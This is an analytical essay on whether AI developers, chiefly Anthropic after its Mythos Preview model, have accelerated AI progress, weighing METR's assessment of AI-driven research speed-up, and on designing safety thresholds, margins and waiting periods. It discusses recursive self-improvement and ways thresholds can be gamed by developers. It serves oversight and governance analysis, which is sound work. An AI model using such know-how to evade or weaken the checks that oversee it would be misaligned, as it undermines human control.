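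Mythos Preview might have been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old pace. METR's claim is about a change in the rate of progress. In April nobody could tell the two apart, because either would appear as a single high point at the end of a chart. By October, Anthropic had enough newer models to distinguish them, at least partly.

Even if METR is right, a year at double speed puts Anthropic only one year ahead of its old trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. METR's claim matters mainly because the faster pace might continue or increase.

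### The scale Anthropic uses

Both claims rely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from its own internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. This lets the company score models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic published the scores only as points on a chart, so others have had to read the values off it.

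Anthropic's internal AECI scores and the public ECI scores are on different scales. Few results connect the two, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on the public index since September 2024. Anthropic's models later gained about 29 AECI points a year, but a point may be worth more on one scale than on the other, so this does not show that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as the industry. Comparing two periods on the same scale is safer.

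Even AECI changes over time. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 previously. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that older models' scores had also shifted slightly. Anyone who put old and new scores in one series could therefore mistake a change in the tests for progress.

The scale is also least reliable at the top, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may train its models more heavily on the skills its internal tests measure, which would inflate the scores without a matching gain in other skills.

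Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outsiders' estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on the public scale, which made it look less remarkable. Epoch AI had not published an official score, however, and at least one of the estimates was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it was not an independent test of the model.

### Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

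Anthropic looked for a break by fitting one line to its models up to a chosen point and another to later models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the Mythos Preview results, gives the figures for two breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Time until Mythos Preview | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | about 4.5 months | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
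| Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on one new model, Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scored one point higher, a line drawn from Opus 4.6 would steepen by about 6 points a year, and a line drawn from Opus 4.5 by less than 3.

The size of the jump is less sensitive to this choice. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. At the old rate, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months. It took two, so Mythos Preview was about four months early. The steeper slope in the table implies a gain of about 11 points, which would make it six or seven months early. The essay suggests that its chart reading may be off. A ten-year jump would have required roughly 157 points.

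Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the old trend. This would make sense if the jump came from something specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size. Leaked information described it as part of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model, so its score does not show that progress at the frontier had returned to the old trend.

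Size may not be the whole explanation either. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train Mythos Preview, roughly in line with the long-term trend in training computation. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible told it in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but would not publish it, and said this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

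If Anthropic is right about this, the jump is weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. It would be a large but ordinary research advance, and the next one might take a while.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

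METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate was an overall judgement based only partly on AECI.

On AECI alone, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers random error within a single method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise in the scores.

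Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 would overstate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make comparisons with their scores misleading and the 1.4 less reliable.

The new data also allow a rough check of Anthropic's two slopes from April. On METR's chart, the trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, very close to the slope Anthropic got with the break at Opus 4.5 and less than half the slope with the break at Opus 4.6. A forecast based on the 4.28 ratio in April would have been badly wrong by October. The check is imperfect because METR's trend includes Mythos Preview itself and Anthropic had changed the set of tests.

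Anthropic's private figures support the same conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's own central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, though that depends on how the company's policy defines the threshold.

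### Models missing from the public record

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at the public models can argue for a single step at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) The unreleased models on METR's chart make that argument much harder to defend, because their results keep rising. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 with the recent internal models.

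A step and a change in rate could both have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by an anonymous commenter, redraws METR's chart in several ways. It finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the points quite well. If the faster growth began ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to start using the new model, it was 1.69 times as fast. So allowing for a step reduces the estimated change in rate without removing it. But dprkay warns that the errors in the scores are very large, and that the true scores might lie on one straight line or on a smooth curve.

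The chart has fewer independent points than it seems to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay thinks they are probably versions of the same underlying models. If so, the two unreleased models add little information beyond what the public ones provided.

Adding internal models could also make the trend look too steep if the chart dates older models by their release and newer ones by when Anthropic first had them. Suppose the top score on such a chart rose 29 points in 12 months, but the newest model would normally have been released three months later. Dated by release, the same gain would have taken 15 months, or about 23 points a year. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to 1.5 times. Anthropic could rule this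 out by publishing when it finished each model.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details were confidential and might help its competitors make faster progress. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and whether they mattered to its findings. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

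An outsider therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. There are good reasons to do so. METR disclosed the redactions and the fact that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument.

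### An earlier doubling at OpenAI

The rate of progress has doubled before. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, progress on the public index went from 6 points a year to 14. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that was still growing in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. This later speed-up also appears on the public index, so the evidence for it does not depend on AECI or on unreleased models.

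On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing AI research, because AI agents were not good enough then. Anthropic might just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, so nostalgebraist asks why its speed-up should have a different cause.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. Its baseline runs for 19 months from March 2024, and reasoning models were already available for about 13 of them. If OpenAI's faster progress had raised the industry baseline, Anthropic's later speed-up would look smaller.

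METR's account is partly compatible with this, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its rate of progress should stay at the new level or fall back as the easy gains from that method run out. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should rise further as the assistants improve. dprkay suspects the speed-up was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently, which would fit the second explanation, but the scores are too noisy to confirm this.

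### What caused the speed-up

METR tentatively estimates that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, then on a simple reading, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

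Anthropic showed METR how much computing power went into each kind of training, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth could not have caused it either, because that growth was already contributing to the earlier progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has read only the public version of the report, says METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted.

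Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to have doubled the rate of progress. Progress comes from both more training computation and better software. If each used to add one unit of progress a year, doubling the rate means adding four units instead of two. If training computation grows no faster and still adds one, software has to add three, so software research must go three times as fast. If software had been adding two units and computation one, software would have to add five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

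Better software also requires experiments. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important, research output rises with the square root of the work. Making research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

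That agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation assumes that AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress, so it can show only that the explanation is consistent. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, especially when it changes what they work on. In an informal survey about Mythos Preview, 130 Anthropic employees reported an average speed-up of about four times. But they were volunteers choosing from a fixed set of options, and the question's example of 1.25 times may have influenced their answers.

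Estimates also differ widely on how much researchers must speed up to double the overall rate of progress. After the survey, Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly a fortyfold speed-up, about ten times what its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned this, because a model from a group of AI forecasters seemed to require only about eightfold. The twelvefold speed-up that staff now report would be more than enough under the forecasters' model but far too little under Anthropic's estimate.

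Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation, but companies also use computing power to test research ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to run more experiments as well, since otherwise the extra ideas would wait in a queue. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

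software progress = (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computing power)⁰·⁴⁵

Suppose AI makes labour three times as productive. If research computing power stays the same, software progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples computing power, progress becomes three times as fast. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and computing power for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research computing for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

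The argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its researchers' productivity. That may be too generous, because extra chips may be hard to get, and using them for research leaves fewer for training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives Tadepalli's answer that AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds the second possibility very hard to believe.

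Spending figures make the argument plausible but do not establish it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. But that category includes training as well as experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Total spending had been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, and steady growth would already have been part of the earlier trend. Computing power could explain the break only if the amount used for experiments had started growing faster.

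METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI could reasonably get the credit for both the increase in productivity and the increase in experiments. But if a regulator capped the computing power available for research, much of the speed-up would disappear even though the AI systems were just as good. METR's larger figure comes closer to describing what started the speed-up, while Tadepalli's is more useful for deciding how to slow it down.

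The interviews also suggest causes that neither split captures well. By dprkay's count, METR quoted 11 researchers. Two mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. One researcher favored a cause other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. AI assistance probably contributed a good deal to the pace of progress by late 2026, but the public evidence cannot show whether its share was nearer a third or four-fifths.

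Anthropic has since proposed some of the figures that would help. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first set, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. A single set cannot explain a change in the rate of progress, but publishing the same figures every quarter could show whether the computing power used for research began to grow faster before or after progress did.

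### Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

If better AI assistants were enough to double the rate of progress, other leading developers should also be speeding up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but people remained involved and the research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

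In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. He credited it with the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release schedule, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models in five weeks.

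These statements may be compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance could be essential to progress while only keeping it at the old rate. The interview also came after three more Gemini 4 releases that the October report did not cover. But four releases in five weeks are little evidence of the rate of progress, since the models offered different balances of speed and depth and Google may have developed them in parallel. Without scores and dates for Google's internal models, Kavukcuoglu's remarks are weaker evidence than the report.

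Google DeepMind's steady trend makes it harder to treat a doubling as the automatic result of giving researchers good AI tools. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies may organise their research differently and each used its own index. To find out whether they really differ, one outside evaluator would need to run the same tests on both companies' internal models at comparable dates.

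### A verdict for each meaning of "sudden"

**A change in rate is very likely.** METR's main estimate, the unreleased models and the break in Anthropic's public scores all support one. A doubling is less certain, because the estimated increase falls to a factor of 1.4 when other developers are included, and to about 1.6 if Mythos Preview was also a step. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to score. There is much less evidence about open-ended work. A complete, dated list of Anthropic's models, all scored on the same difficult tests, could overturn the conclusion by showing that the old trend still fits. Six more months of results on the old trend would suggest that the faster pace was temporary.

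Mythos Preview was probably also a small step, worth roughly four to seven months of progress. We are only moderately confident in this estimate, because one model's score can be wrong and the change in the rate of progress may have begun earlier. The best test would be the scores of models that Anthropic trained between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If those scores rose evenly, there was no step. Mythos Preview was almost certainly not a jump of ten years or more on this scale, since even a large error in its score would leave it far short of that.

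The evidence does not show that Anthropic has passed a tipping point. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, with each speed-up causing the next, would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether that happens depends on whether the gains from research grow fast enough to sustain the feedback, which a single doubling can't establish. Confidence should be low in either direction. If software progress kept getting faster while Anthropic's chips and research staff stayed the same, the case for a tipping point would be much stronger.

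AECI cannot show a jump in AI's effects on society, and revenue is an uncertain guide to one. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could occur without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If OpenAI started with 90% of the two companies' combined revenue and grew 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grew tenfold, the total would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A stronger case for a jump in effects would need an abrupt change in output or employment across many industries, including ones that do not sell AI.

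## Set a rule on a quantity that rises gradually

A safety rule has to take effect at a specific point, even if the danger it guards against grows smoothly. The harm from car crashes rises gradually with speed, with no jump at 50 kilometres per hour, but a town that wants slower traffic still sets a speed limit. Similarly, AI companies and lawmakers require stronger safeguards for models that pass a threshold.

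### Lines without a natural break

The exact position of a line is arbitrary, because a model just above it is hardly more dangerous than one just below. The same is true of a speed limit. A town could sensibly choose 45 or 55, though not 150. But it needs some number so that drivers know the rule in advance, police can check speeds with a radar gun, and every speeding case doesn't become an argument about what was reasonable.

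AI developers have a further reason to set a threshold early. Once a company has spent a fortune training a model, it has a strong motive to decide that the model doesn't need expensive safeguards. If it has already said which result would require them, others can at least see if it changes its mind. Competition strengthens that motive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when companies' thresholds differ and outsiders can't check them, each company is under pressure to match the least cautious.

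The objection that the line is arbitrary is stronger when a lot depends on which side of it a model falls. If crossing it delays a company by a year, developers will aim to stop just short, and a small error in a test could determine whether the delay applies. If moving the line slightly would change a great deal, the rule probably needs smaller steps; otherwise, it hardly matters that the number is arbitrary. A known tipping point would give a better reason for choosing a particular number, but the line should then sit well below it to leave time to act.

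A threshold is useful as an agreement that a certain result will trigger a certain action, but it is misleading to treat everything below it as safe. A model that falls short of a threshold for biological weapons may still be very good at fraud, and one that falls a single point short is barely safer than one that reaches it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies less on fixed tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. Developers can then use evidence that nobody foresaw, but Anthropic admits that they may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. The two approaches can be combined by using a fixed line to determine when a developer has to make its argument.

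### Four kinds of threshold

Current rules draw lines on four different quantities. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| What the line is on | Rule | Where the line is |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations |
| Training compute | California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations |
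| Described capability | OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" cyber risk: for example, the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Expected harm | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Rate of progress | Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of AI |
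| Rate of progress | OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

**Training compute** is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. In the EU, a general-purpose model above a compute threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. California uses its own compute threshold to define a "frontier model", and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

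As training methods improve, a model can stay under a fixed compute threshold and still be as capable as models that were once far above it. Suppose better methods make the same amount of computing three times as effective each year. After two years, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would be as good as one that used 9 × 10²⁵ before. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, all the leading models exceed the threshold, so it no longer separates them. If Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ operations for Mythos Preview is right, that model used ten times California's threshold and a hundred times the EU's.

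Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers largely assumed better AI would come from more pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, while companies were turning to models that use more computing power on each answer. Both laws also count computation from later stages of training, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions after release. A developer can therefore stay below the line by training a smaller model and having it use more computation per answer.

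**Described capabilities** are closer to what people fear, and a description can apply to any model, however the developer built it. But words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and companies can rewrite the descriptions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* set a threshold at AI that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. In April, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic accepted that many models already met this wording if taken literally, but said that reading did not match the risk it was worried about. By July, the threshold required a model that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists.

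The new wording is more precise and may well describe the danger better. It also makes the threshold harder to reach, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the change corrects the rule or weakens it.

OpenAI avoids another kind of drift in its biological threshold by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, twenty small increases could add up to a large one without any of them reaching the threshold.

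A company can also make a capability look weaker by limiting how much text a model has to work with during testing. In one simulated attack on a corporate network, giving models ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%. A company can even avoid setting a threshold. Anthropic put off setting one for cyberattacks and then dropped the category, so Mythos Preview triggered no safeguards under its policy, although Anthropic chose to restrict access to the model. GPT-5.5, a weaker model from OpenAI, triggered extra safeguards under that company's policy.

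**Expected harm** comes closest to what the rule is meant to prevent. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × damage per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. The result depends on who can use the model as well as on what it can do. A model might exceed the threshold if anyone can use it, but stay below if the company limits access to vetted customers. The result can also change while the model stays the same, as attackers learn to use it or defenders get better at fixing weaknesses.

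The calculation is easy to manipulate because many of the numbers are guesses. In the paper's example, public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep that below $1 billion, the company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But the starting figure for worldwide cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other main inputs are the paper's own assumptions. The paper also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. Its $1 billion limit is only loosely comparable to the one in SB 53, which applies to a single incident rather than a year's attacks. The example helps show which facts an auditor would need, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

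The **rate of progress** affects how much time people have to prepare. A fast rate can be dangerous even if no single model is, because defences against the previous model may be out of date by the time they are ready. Anthropic defines doubling the rate as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain per year, the usual combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold.

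These thresholds depend heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Suppose the rate went from 10 points a year to 19. Double the older rate would be 20 points a year, barely above the newer rate, while double the newer rate would be 38. Anthropic's February policy used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The July version also requires double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

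A moving baseline has the opposite problem. If progress sped up by 50% every year and the rule compared each year with the last, the ratio would never reach two, even though progress would be about five times as fast after four years. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, or credit the speed-up to extra chips instead of AI.

### A common floor for every company

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that an outsider could check and every major company could accept, leaving each free to be stricter. For AI research, they looked for the least demanding rule consistent with what the companies had already written. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", so they had to choose between Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

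These are more alike than they seem. A year at double speed produces 12 months of extra progress. So do three months at five times the normal speed, since each month adds four extra. The paper takes OpenAI's "several months" to mean three and proposes this test:

(*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) ≥ 5*r*₀, with *t*₂ − *t*₁ at least three months

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of an earlier and a later leading model from the same company, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the models' dates. The normal rate, *r*₀, comes from a fixed past period. For a company with a normal rate of 16 points a year, the test requires a gain of at least 20 points in three months. By the paper's calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the normal rate.

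The rule is clear and easy to check, but it misses slower accelerations that last. A company that ran at four times its normal speed for a year would never trigger it, despite making three years of extra progress, three times the amount considered alarming under the rule. A better floor would also apply to the extra progress accumulated over a year. The test is also backward-looking, because the new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason every company should be willing to accept the rule, but it is also a reason not to rely on the rule alone.

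Anterola and colleagues propose a series of thresholds for cyberattacks. The lowest applies when a model can complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack. No model did so before 2026, and they argue that a change from no complete attacks to some is harder to dispute than a figure like 5%. However, the average number of completed steps had already risen from 11 in November 2025 to 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April, so the change looks abrupt partly because the threshold counts only complete attacks.

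The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering it. But with the chosen interval, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so the chance of triggering the rule depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive number would work better.

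Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible numerical threshold for biology. A biological attack fails if any of its stages fails. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of written knowledge, but further gains can add little while practical laboratory work remains the obstacle. No available test meets all three requirements of being hard enough, being widely accepted and covering every stage.

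Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is also almost nothing to check an estimate against. In trials at Anthropic, people's scores with help from two successive models were 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as without it, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be chance. The paper describes what evidence a future threshold would need but doesn't set a number, which seems better than inventing one.

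### How far below the line to act

Safeguards have to start before a model's measured score reaches the line, because tests are imperfect and infrequent. Suppose a score rises by 15 points a year, a company tests its best model every three months, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. These figures are invented, but the rate is close to Anthropic's before its recent speed-up.

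The best model gains 15/4 = 3.75 points between tests. A test may also underestimate the true score, so the company must allow another 3.3 points (1.645 standard deviations of error) to be 95% confident of covering the difference. Together these make a margin of about 7 points, so if the line is at 150, safeguards should start when a model scores 143.

| Points gained per year | Months between tests | Standard deviation of error | Margin needed |
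|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 5.4 |

If progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the company must raise the margin from 7 to about 11 points or test twice as often. The larger margin still gives less warning, about four and a half months instead of more than five.

The calculation assumes that safeguards are ready to switch on. If they take six months to build, work on them must start another 7.5 points earlier at the slower rate, or 15 points earlier at the faster one. The calculation also assumes steady progress. Anthropic's leading score rose by roughly 8 to 11 points in the two months before Mythos Preview, so a 7-point margin would not have been enough. A company that thinks such jumps are likely needs a larger margin or a rule requiring it to test models during training.

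### Smaller steps, fixed dates and waiting periods

If safeguards increase in stages, less depends on any single threshold. A company might use a model only internally at first, then offer it to vetted customers, and finally release it to the public, with a stricter test at each stage. A small measurement error would then add or remove one stage of protection instead of all of it. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

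Scheduled reviews don't need a threshold, so they can catch dangers that nobody thought to write one for. Under its February policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the speed of progress. If scores rise 30 points a year, they can rise 15 points between reviews six months apart, so a review should also take place whenever a score has risen by a set amount.

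A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before developers use it to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Such a rule slows the feedback from AI research even if nobody knows how strong that feedback is. If each generation takes three months to train and must then wait 90 days, a company can complete only about two cycles a year. With a 14-day wait, it can complete three or four. The rule still needs a definition of "much stronger", and a company could avoid the rule by calling a new model a minor update.

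Delaying one part of the work may also achieve little if the rest continues. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI has proposed a threshold that moves as safety methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests measuring progress by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The measure, called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct piece of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the correct piece a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

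*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit.

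OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The proposal is not yet a rule. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss would not become outdated every time pretraining became more efficient, because better pretraining methods lower loss just as extra chips do. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

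| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

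Kaplan also objects that developers could change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's further warning that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Companies' figures aren't directly comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own computer code. Davidmanheim adds that they divide text into pieces of different sizes. If predicting a word adds 1.8 to the total loss, a model that splits the word in two averages 0.9 per piece, while one that splits it in three averages 0.6. The second model seems much closer to the limit, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring loss per character on the same text would make the figures comparable, but loss would still not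 reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much that omission matters. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, which would still greatly help people who need time to prepare. But the estimate may not apply to those companies, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into the later stages.

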